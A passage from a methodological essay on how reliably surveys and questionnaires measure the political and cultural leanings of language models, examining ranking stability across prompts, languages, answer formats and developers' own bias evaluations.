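where *a* is the starting level and *b* is how strongly the score responds to the position. If two models have the same *a* and the same *b*, the difference between their scores is *b* times the difference in their positions. Nobody needs to know *a*, which is why a comparison can do without a centre. If *a* differs between the models, the comparison is off by exactly that difference. If *b* differs, a real gap can shrink, grow or change sign depending on where on the scale the models are.

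Language models use the same scale differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked seven models to rate the political risk in calls from the text alone. Two models gave zero to more than 99 percent of the calls, while the other five gave scores above zero to 12 to 42 percent of them. On a call in which managers discussed tariffs, OpenAI's model gave 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gave 0, although both mentioned the tariffs when explaining their scores. Qwen's *b* for political risk was close to zero.

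A high ranking reliability does not rule out this kind of problem. If one model ticks "agree" and another "disagree" regardless of the statement, and both do so under every prompt, the formula treats the resulting gap of almost five points on the social axis of the Political Compass as a true difference between the models. The coefficient shows that the order would recur with other prompts of the same kind, but whether that order reflects political positions depends on the items. Questionnaires that balance left-wing and right-wing statements, as Faulborn and colleagues' did, give much better grounds for thinking that it does.

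Placing a model beside voters is also a comparison, but it requires the questionnaire to work the same way for people and software. That is a stronger assumption than invariance between two chatbots that receive the same text and return an option label. Santurkar and colleagues encountered a minor version of this problem. The people in their surveys saw the answers in a natural order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", but the researchers shuffled the order for the models, so people and models weren't answering quite the same question. Some pairs of models are also badly matched, especially a base model and its fine-tuned successor, which may differ in how they answer as well as in what they favour.

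### Are errors shared in practice?

There is some reason to expect it, since developers train their models on similar text. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested 16 models on a non-political task. Each model read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rated seven aspects of the teaching. Hardy and Kim compared these ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. Because people and models all use rating scales differently, they checked only whether two sources ranked a pair of lessons in the same order, instead of comparing absolute ratings.

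The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably explained only about 15 percent of the error in predicting pupils' learning, and most of the rest was common to the models. Combining the models didn't help, and their ratings matched the learning gains worse even where the vote was unanimous.

If errors in political surveys behave similarly, comparisons between models are more reliable than claims about where models fall on an absolute scale. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes an error that all models share, but averaging across models does not. All 43 models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study fell on the Democratic side of the voter scale, but this would then be weaker evidence than 43 separate observations, because a shared reaction to the format could move them all. However, rating lessons differs from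 answering questions about abortion, and the earnings-call figures show that a large part of the error can be specific to one model. Direct evidence has to come from opinion surveys that tested several models with the same changes to the survey.

### Shuffled answers in OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues supplied the first evidence of this kind in 2023. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs all the OpinionQA questions a second time, with the answer options in random order. Every model received the same random order for each question, so the models could share any error it caused. They concluded that the scores changed a little, but the ranking of the models and the groups they most resembled stayed the same.

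The figures below, from their published tables, are each model's similarity to Americans who call themselves moderate. The average change, −0.021, is the shared part. The last column is each model's change minus that average.

| Model | Survey order | Shuffled | Change | Model-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.822 | 0.811 | −0.011 | +0.010 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | 0.814 | 0.801 | −0.013 | +0.008 |
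| j1-grande (base) | 0.810 | 0.806 | −0.004 | +0.017 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.804 | 0.796 | −0.008 | +0.013 |
| davinci (base) | 0.792 | 0.800 | +0.008 | +0.029 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.763 | 0.713 | −0.050 | −0.029 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.716 | 0.670 | −0.046 | −0.025 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.706 | 0.655 | −0.051 | −0.030 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.705 | 0.687 | −0.018 | +0.003 |

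The error was not mainly shared. Several models deviated from the common drop by more than the drop itself, and the scores of OpenAI's tuned models mostly fell far more than those of the base models. The ranking still held up, with 32 of the 36 pairs keeping their order, because the models' scores were initially up to 0.117 apart. Estimated from these two columns, the reliability of a ranking based on a single option order is about 0.93 for all nine models but about 0.57 for the five highest-scoring ones. Two option orders are very few for such an estimate, but the difference is large.

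Changing the prompt format reordered the models whose scores were close. On 500 contentious questions, Santurkar and colleagues added an instruction to choose one option and, in one version, also an example of a completed answer. Under the standard prompt, the top five models were, in order, ada (0.826), j1-jumbo, j1-grande, j1-grande-v2-beta and davinci (0.793). With the example added, j1-grande-v2-beta came first (0.853), davinci second and ada last of the five (0.832). Nine of the ten pairs among these five switched order. The other four models, all tuned models from OpenAI, kept their order and stayed well below the top five.

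The broad grouping of models stayed the same, but the order within the upper half of the ranking changed, so Santurkar and colleagues' statement that the ranking stayed the same is only partly right. The standard prompt showed ada representing Americans better than davinci, but that result depended on the prompt. The finding that OpenAI's tuned models match the public less well than the base models held in both tests. Messing makes the same distinction for benchmarks in general, arguing that unstable scores make the order of closely spaced models uninterpretable. Larger changes, such as a change of language, can reverse the order of some models that are further apart.

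### Base models beside feedback-trained ones

The study became well known for comparing which groups the models resemble. The base models were all closest to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious ones. Base davinci matched people earning under $30,000 better than those earning $100,000 or more (0.801 to 0.777), while text-davinci-003 matched the higher earners better (0.708 to 0.692).

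Comparisons of this form first subtract a model's similarity to one group from its similarity to another, then subtract one model's result from another's. The first subtraction removes anything that lowers the model's similarity to both groups equally. This matters for text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Because people in any group disagree among themselves, concentrating probability this way reduces the model's similarity to nearly every group, whatever answer it prefers.

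The double difference held up well when the options were shuffled. With the options in survey order, text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives by 0.038 and davinci by 0.001, a difference of 0.037. With the options shuffled, the figures were 0.047 and −0.009, a difference of 0.056. The contrast by income also kept its direction.

This pattern did not extend to every developer's tuned models. AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta was slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives in the survey order, but clearly closer to conservatives in the shuffled order. Santurkar and colleagues describe it as behaving much like a base model. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about OpenAI's products of that period, but gives little support to the general claim that human feedback makes models liberal.

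Calling text-davinci-003 liberal also needs qualification. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers came closest to the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but missed the variety of opinion within those groups. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent. A comparison based only on the most common answers would have rated it an excellent match for Democrats.

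### How developers report political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their own political-bias tests, and both present the results mainly as comparisons between models. The tests evaluate replies to open-ended requests instead of multiple-choice answers, and neither places models on a left-right scale.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded every reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The two GPT-5 models did better on all five faults and scored about 30 percent lower overall than the earlier GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were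 0.107 and 0.138 respectively. In every model family OpenAI tested, charged liberal questions made replies less objective than charged conservative ones did.

Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a score of 0.107 is hard to interpret by itself. The comparison with GPT-5 is more useful. The fall from 0.107 to 0.075 is a difference of 0.032 wherever the zero point lies, but the reported reduction of 30 percent depends on the zero point because it is a ratio. If a perfectly objective reply would score 0.05 under this strict rubric, the same fall would remove more than half of the bias above that level.

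OpenAI also makes the absolute claim that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in real use show signs of political bias. As the company notes, the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles such questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models from five companies. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, but from opposite political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides with similar depth and quality.

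| Model | Even-handed | System prompt | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | Not stated |

Anthropic treats the top four as similar, which is sensible given how close they are. The middle of the table is more doubtful. Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) calling for even-handedness, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the result, so the difference in setup may account for some of the five or six points between GPT-5 and the Claude models. In the terms of the decomposition, this is model-specific error introduced by the design, and adding more questions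 wouldn't reduce it.

The order also depends on which quality is graded. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of replies. Llama 4, which ranked last for even-handedness, came fourth on this measure with 31 percent, and Gemini, which had ranked first, was in the bottom two.

Both companies used one of their own models as the grader. If a grader is equally strict with every model, the error cancels when the models are compared, but a preference for a certain style of reply doesn't cancel if some models write in that style more than others. Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark suggests that graders deserve attention. The choice of judging model accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the result and judges' disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7 percent, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than half a percent.

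Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5. The two agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of the pairs, compared with 85 percent between human graders in a similar exercise, and the models' overall scores under the two graders had a correlation of 0.86. A correlation is unaffected by any uniform difference in strictness, so it is the right statistic for comparing models. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, so the widest gap in the table, which is Llama 4's, is also the one that depends most on the choice of grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that only said an issue was complex without doing what the user had asked, while Claude failed them.

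Anthropic repeated the test in June 2026 for the release of Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 presented opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7 percent of requests, the lowest rate of the three. Since the earlier test, Anthropic had made a small change to how its software handles replies in unusual formats, and this alone had slightly altered the older models' scores. Anthropic left Claude Fable 5 out of the chart because it had not rerun that model under the new set-up.

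## The case for claims limited to one setting

Giving two models the same questions makes their scores comparable, but the comparison might not hold with other questions or in ordinary conversation. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues therefore urged researchers to make "local rather than global claims" about models' values and opinions. Taken strictly, this advice applies to rankings as well as placements on an absolute scale, so a researcher who gives two models a forced-choice questionnaire in English learns only how they answer such questionnaires in English.

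### What it takes to get an answer

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models in January 2024: two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. They set the temperature to zero so that differences between answers would come from the prompt rather than chance.

Few models chose an option without being pushed, so the researchers tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to answer only with the label, and the second added that the model had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well. One version of Mistral 7B gave a usable answer to every statement under all four instructions. The GPT-3.5 models answered at least 80 percent of the statements, and the GPT-4 models answered almost none.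 The Llama 2 models complied with the two milder instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is poor evidence of what it would otherwise express. However, their check of 100 unusable replies shows that some models favor one side without being forced to. In 22 percent of these replies the model argued for only one side, while in 63 percent it argued for both. Researchers can record these one-sided arguments by reading the replies, even though they don't fit a four-option questionnaire.

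### Ten wordings and a blog post

To test the effect of wording, Röttger and colleagues used two models that usually complied, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They asked for the model's opinion on each Political Compass statement in ten ways, such as "What is your view on" and "How do you perceive", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. These are the positions they quote:

| Model | Wording | Economic | Social |
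|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective on" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | "How do you perceive" | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model moved about three points on a 20-point scale, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. That comparison is striking partly because the website put the two candidates so close together. The changes in individual answers are harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on how the question was worded, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

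The researchers then removed the answer options and asked the same two models to write or speak about each statement in ten situations, such as a personal blog, a podcast or a town hall meeting. They still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement and neither, and its labels matched those of human annotators at least 99 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its writing. Mistral did the same with 23 statements.

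No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, as some should have if the new format had scrambled the models' opinions. The one-way pattern suggests a change in response style, either a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements or a habit of disagreeing in essays. On the Political Compass, disagreeing more often tends to make a respondent look more libertarian. On social statements, 85 percent of GPT-3.5's changes and 69 percent of Mistral's were in that direction. The reversals are therefore weaker evidence that the models lack stable positions than the raw counts suggest, but they are strong evidence against relying on a questionnaire that doesn't balance its statements.

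Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the experiment undermines their coordinates much more than their quadrant. The economic order of the two models may also have held. Both of Mistral's positions in the table are to the left of both of GPT-3.5's, although the closest two are only 0.4 apart. On the social axis the ranges overlap, but under the one wording that appears for both models, "How do you perceive", Mistral is more libertarian as well as further left. The table gives only four of the twenty positions, which is too few to show that the order held under every wording. The four are enough to show that wording didn't affect both models in the same way, since "perceive" gave Mistral the more left-wing of its two positions and GPT-3.5 the less left-wing of its own.

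### Changes of format and differences between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) extended the criticism to cultural values and to larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the models replied with a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

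This benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. National averages lie close together because people in every country disagree among themselves, whereas a model at a temperature of zero usually gives one option. Each question had four options, spaced 0.33 apart, so any change in the model's answer is at least that large. A shift of more than 0.114 is a serious problem for a study that claims a model is closer to Japan than to France, but it doesn't mean that the model has reversed its opinions.

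Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that a model might reveal without being asked about its values. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Models then rated 600 pairs of letters. The researchers varied the task in four ways: having models rate letters separately or together, asking for an explanation before the rating, changing the number of scale points, and assigning a different role, such as career coach. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 14 had a statistically significant effect. Some preferences were much more stable than others. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for an explanation had an effect of 0.77 on the preference for long-term over short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on the preference concerning power distance,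 or acceptance of hierarchy.

Another experiment tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. The five models answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, and Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. This is a good reason not to call a model "Western" based on one or two dimensions. The same was true of real people's scores in those countries, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models. The models were also imitating countries, and they may answer differently without a role.

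### When the model can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked the model to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, with no neutral option. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option affected the result. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that required a preference and then on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

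The claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally therefore needs the qualification "when it has to choose". People who have to pick between two equally good options may also have a habitual choice, and few observers would call that habit a deep conviction. But a model that always answers neutrally when it can doesn't necessarily treat countries equally in every task. Developers may have trained it to answer sensitive questions neutrally, and a weak preference could still affect decisions where it can't stay neutral. Researchers who use only one of the two scales should specify which, because the scales measure different things.

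### Which values a model ranks highest

A value profile describes which values a model ranks highest, such as benevolence, tradition or power. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured the profiles of eight open models with two versions of a standard values questionnaire, one with 40 items and one with 21. They also took 104 questions from real conversations and advice columns, and calculated the probability each model assigned to several prewritten replies that expressed different values. The two questionnaires produced similar profiles, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the profile from the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28.

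Song and colleagues argue that questionnaire items reveal what they measure, so a model can answer them consistently without favouring the same values elsewhere. When they rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, answers to personality items became much less consistent, while the effect on value items was smaller and could have been chance. The prewritten replies are an imperfect test too, since their style as well as their values can affect the probability a model assigns them. But people's questionnaire profiles did predict which of these replies they identified with, so the choice of replies can't fully explain the gap. A value profile from a questionnaire is therefore a fair description of how a model fills in questionnaires, but it is a poor basis for predicting the model's advice.

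### One model, many characters

These results all concern particular tests, but a more general argument is that a language model isn't the kind of thing that has a single set of values. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) notes that a model is trained to continue text. Given a conversation with a helpful assistant, it will most likely write what such an assistant would say, and it will do the same for a villain. The model can produce either character, and neither is its "true" voice.

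Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can give consistent answers without settling on an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They describe the chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows. On this view, a questionnaire's wording helps select the character, and the score describes only that character.

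Experiments with questionnaires also suggest that the values a model expresses depend on the setting. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that unrelated text, such as a conversation about another topic, significantly changed the values that models expressed. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that the values of characters played by models were less stable across conversations than people's values are.

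The main reply is that Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, while the public mostly uses models with further training. Röttger and colleagues raise this point against their own position. Alignment training gives a model default positions, which researchers can measure. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that a model can play many characters but argue that later training refines one, the Assistant. They argue that the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished chatbot behaves, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

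Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found signs of such a default inside three open-weight models. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles differed most along a scale from fantastical characters to professional ones, such as reviewers and analysts. The models' ordinary behaviour was close to the professional end. Coding and practical questions kept the models there, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default.

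The default can also persist when a model plays another character. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), the action a model would have taken without a persona already suited the assigned persona at about three quarters of decision points. The persona changed some decisions, but the default limited its effect.

This evidence makes it reasonable to speak of a default character, but it doesn't establish a default opinion on every political question. A model could remain a polite professional while giving different answers about taxes. Defenders can say that a stable character may behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, defines a persona by consistent values, not identical behaviour. But asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts" hardly changes the situation, and consistent values wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5 changed its answer about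 sex outside marriage. Forced choices are also a poor way to find a default, since several models that Röttger and colleagues tested picked no option by default.

### Whether newer models are more stable

Röttger and colleagues thought that more thorough alignment might make future models more stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They sent 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and measured how widely the values in the models' answers varied. They report that this spread narrowed over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models.

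The improvement is less clear among recent chatbots. The GPT comparison begins with GPT-2, a base model from 2019, so it mixes the effects of newer technology and instruction training. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The two Claude 4.6 models had the widest spreads in the table, at 0.453 and 0.480. Context still mattered when models reasoned before answering. Their values shifted 10 to 14 percent less in response to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy, but 13 percent more in response to risk.

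*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested whether the story around a gamble changed a model's choice. In six of seven model families, the newer model stayed closer to the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. The newer models more often went directly to the calculation. A question about abortion can't be answered by such a calculation, so this result may not carry over to political surveys.

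Another measure shows no steady progress across releases. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how evenly they treated matching requests from opposite political sides. GPT-4o scored 40.4 percent, GPT-5 scored 64.7, GPT-5.2 fell to 43.0 and GPT-5.5 rose to 57.2. Treating both sides evenly is a different property from giving the same answer to a reworded question, but the scores show that a later release can be less consistent than an earlier one.

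Stability also depends on the topic. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that some positions changed easily with the prompt, but no prompting technique altered the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the treatment of Palestinians. Grok-3-mini kept its positions most often and Mistral 7B least often.

The same model can look stable in one test and unstable in another. GPT-3.5 rarely changed its vote in the parliamentary test of Chen and colleagues, but Röttger and colleagues found that it contradicted itself on more than a third of the Political Compass statements. Part of the difference may arise because Röttger and colleagues counted a contradiction if even one answer among ten wordings differed. Concrete parliamentary motions may also be easier to answer consistently than the Political Compass's slogans.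 Researchers therefore can't assume that a new model is stable because it is new, or that an old one is unstable on every test.

### How far a result can reach

Taken literally, the local view would make almost any test useless, because nobody needs to know only how one version of GPT-3.5 answered one prompt in January 2024. Even when a test resembles real use, researchers must infer from their own prompts how a model will respond to the prompts users write. The critics also generalize when they conclude that language models lack stable opinions, since the wording experiment behind that conclusion covered two models and one questionnaire.

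The critics themselves take a more moderate position. Röttger and colleagues accept that consistent results from a large and varied set of tests may support broader claims. Khan and colleagues write that their findings don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and look for conditions under which their own results fail.

Wording and context also affect people's answers to surveys. Survey researchers still generalize because they have studied how large these effects are. Röttger and colleagues consider the instability of models "much more extreme", but that is a difference of degree, which researchers can measure. For example, they can use the reliability formulas from educational testing to calculate how many prompts a claim needs.

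A more defensible rule is that a claim may cover the range of conditions the researcher sampled, and may go further only with more evidence. Debevc and colleagues follow this rule by averaging 300 configurations of the Political Compass. Their averages support claims about multiple-choice answers much better than claims about essays. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) samples a wider range of tasks. It measures a model's stance on politicians' social media posts with five direct questions and two open-ended tasks, in which the model replies to the post or comments on it.

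Researchers still have to decide which conditions matter, and that depends on how the model will be used. A school choosing a chatbot has good reason to care what the chatbot writes when a pupil asks for help with an essay on taxation, but little reason to care how it answers when a prompt threatens someone's grandmother.

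## Whether rankings of models survive a change of language, wording or questionnaire

A ranking of language models tested in English is more useful if it also holds when people use the models in Spanish or French. The order can change if switching languages shifts the models' scores by different amounts. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, most pairs of models kept their order. Translation changes far more of the test, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured how it affects comparisons between models.

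### Five models in three languages

They gave the Political Compass Test to five models, using the website's official version in each language and assigning no role. Almost every request (3,711 of 3,720) produced a usable answer, so refusals can't explain the results. These are the average positions over four runs:

| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
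|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

Fourteen of the fifteen positions are left-libertarian, so the broad placement mostly survived the change of language, but the order of the models did not. Five models make ten pairs, and a *rank reversal* occurs when the two models in a pair swap places. Between English and Spanish, four pairs reversed on each axis. Between English and French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis.

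These counts can make the reordering look more widespread than it is. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which is the rightmost of the five models in English and the leftmost in Spanish. The other four models keep the same order.

Counting reversals can also miss a serious failure. GPT-3.5 is to the right of GPT-5.2 on the economic axis in both English and French, so the pair doesn't count as a reversal, but the gap grows from 0.06 points in English to 6.56 in French. A researcher who tested only in English would conclude that the two models had practically the same economic position, while one who tested only in French would report one of the largest differences in the study.

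### Near-ties and real reversals

Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that some reversals involve models with almost equal scores. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, are only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, and another four runs could put them the other way round. Their published coordinates make it possible to separate such near-ties from the rest:

| Change of language | Axis | Reversed pairs | More than 0.5 points apart in both languages |
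|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | Economic | 4 | 3 |
| English to Spanish | Social | 4 | 0 |
| English to French | Economic | 4 | 3 |
| English to French | Social | 5 | 3 |

Nine of the seventeen reversals are therefore between models that were clearly apart in both languages. Half a point is an arbitrary cut-off, but a cut-off based on the variation between runs gives a similar result. If each gap has to be more than twice its standard error in both languages, nine reversals also remain, and seven of them are the same pairs. The clearest case is on the economic axis, where GPT-3.5 is 0.78 points to the left of Mistral Large in English and 5.31 points to its right in French.

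Some comparisons do hold across languages because the models' scores are far apart. In English, GPT-3.5 scores at least 1.4 points more authoritarian than any other model, and it remains the most authoritarian in all three languages. None of the nine reversals on the social axis involves it.

The other four models show that rankings can fail even when most of the error is shared. Each becomes more libertarian in Spanish and still more so in French, and their average social score falls from −5.69 to −6.60 and then to −7.16. The variance of this shared shift is about 0.51, compared with 0.20 for the model-specific part. But the four models' averages over the three languages all lie between −6.57 and −6.37, so there is hardly any difference to rank. The formula from generalizability theory gives an estimated reliability of zero for a one-language ranking of these four, and about 0.61 when the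 outlier GPT-3.5 is included.

### Why a broad placement can outlast a ranking

On the English economic axis, errors upset rankings more easily than broad placements. The model nearest the centre is 4.87 points from it, so only a larger error could put it on the wrong side. Two models are on average only 0.58 points apart, and their order can reverse if their errors differ by more than the gap between them.

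If a change of language shifted each model's score at random, with a standard deviation of one point, a model at −4.87 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing zero. Two models 0.58 points apart would swap places about one time in three, and two models three points apart about one time in sixty.

The usual argument for relative claims assumes that models are well separated and that they share most of the error. When models are clustered together far from zero, "left of zero" is more likely to survive a change of language or wording than "left of GPT-4o". It isn't necessarily more accurate, since a habit of disagreeing with the test's statements could also keep every model on the libertarian side. GPT-3.5 crossed to the authoritarian side in French, so a model-specific error can be large enough to change even a broad placement.

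### Other translations, rewordings and a second questionnaire

A model's score could change because the official translation altered a statement's meaning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the Spanish version before looking at any answers and flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed. These accounted for about a fifth of the total movement between English and Spanish, and leaving them out didn't change the direction of any well-supported shift.

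They then used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English original. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. The models' shifts from English were still similar, with correlations of 0.94 or more between the old and new translations. Because there are only five models, GPT-3.5 has a large effect on these correlations. Without it, the economic correlations fall to about 0.8 for Spanish and 0.85 for French, which is still a fairly close match. Thirteen of the seventeen reversals also occurred with the new translations.

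Rewording the questionnaires made more difference. The researchers translated each one into German and back, which changed the phrasing of most statements but was meant to preserve their content. This test changed the statements themselves, whereas Röttger and colleagues had reworded the question around each statement. With the new wording, GPT-3.5's economic shift of 2.1 points to the right in Spanish disappeared. Four of the five models now moved clearly to the left in Spanish; previously, only Mistral Large had.

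In English, too, four models' economic scores were 0.9 to 2.5 points higher on the reworded questionnaire. All four moved to the right, so part of the error is shared, but the shifts differ by up to 1.6 points, which is more than the distance between the leftmost and rightmost models on the original English version. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so some of the change may have causes other than the wording.

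The contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 held throughout. From English to French, the two models moved apart by 6.5 points with the official questionnaires, 7.3 with the new translations and 5.7 with the reworded versions, so GPT-3.5 evidently answers differently in French.

Scores on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also changed with the language, but for a different set of models. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved left on economics in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 did not move right as it had on the first questionnaire. Only Mistral Large showed the same clear leftward shift on both. A researcher therefore can't measure how Spanish affects a model's scores on one test and use that to correct its scores on another.

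### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad asked a similar question about the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They gave its ten survey questions to twelve models, all in English, under 30 instructions that combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one instruction ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question they calculated

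noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between seeds + variation between prompts) ÷ variation between models

where each variation is a standard deviation. Above 1, a single administration can't reliably tell the model from the average of the group. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question for which they could calculate it.

For example, GPT-4o's answers on whether abortion is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10, varied by 1.03 between seeds and 0.98 between prompts, while the models' averages varied by 1.46. The ratio is therefore (1.03 + 0.98) ÷ 1.46, or 1.38. But independent errors partly cancel, so adding their standard deviations normally overstates the combined noise. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their formula is a conservative upper bound. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares instead gives a combined noise of 1.42 and a ratio of 0.97,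 just below the threshold. With this formula, the count falls from 49 to 37, which is 32 percent of the combinations.

The ratio also describes one answer to one prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad report map positions averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent, and averaging ten independent errors divides their standard deviation by about three. The ratio is thus a good argument against studies that use a single prompt, but it overstates the uncertainty of Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates.

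Some of the variation between prompts may not be error. Every instruction tells the model that it is a person, such as "an average human being", "an individual" or "a world citizen", and a world citizen could reasonably answer differently from an average person about national pride. The human role may also shrink the ratio's denominator, the spread between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that the variance between models was typically about 61 percent lower when the models had to answer as a prototypical human. If the spread in Nguyen and Ahmad's study shrank as much and the noise stayed the same, the role alone would have raised the ratio by a factor of 1.6. However, Nguyen and Ahmad's instructions were milder, and the role may have reduced the noise too.

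The "signal" is the spread between models, so the ratio tests comparisons between models, not their placement on the map. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be very large even though their location was well established. This helps explain how Nguyen and Ahmad could find so much noise and still replicate the earlier finding of a Western placement.

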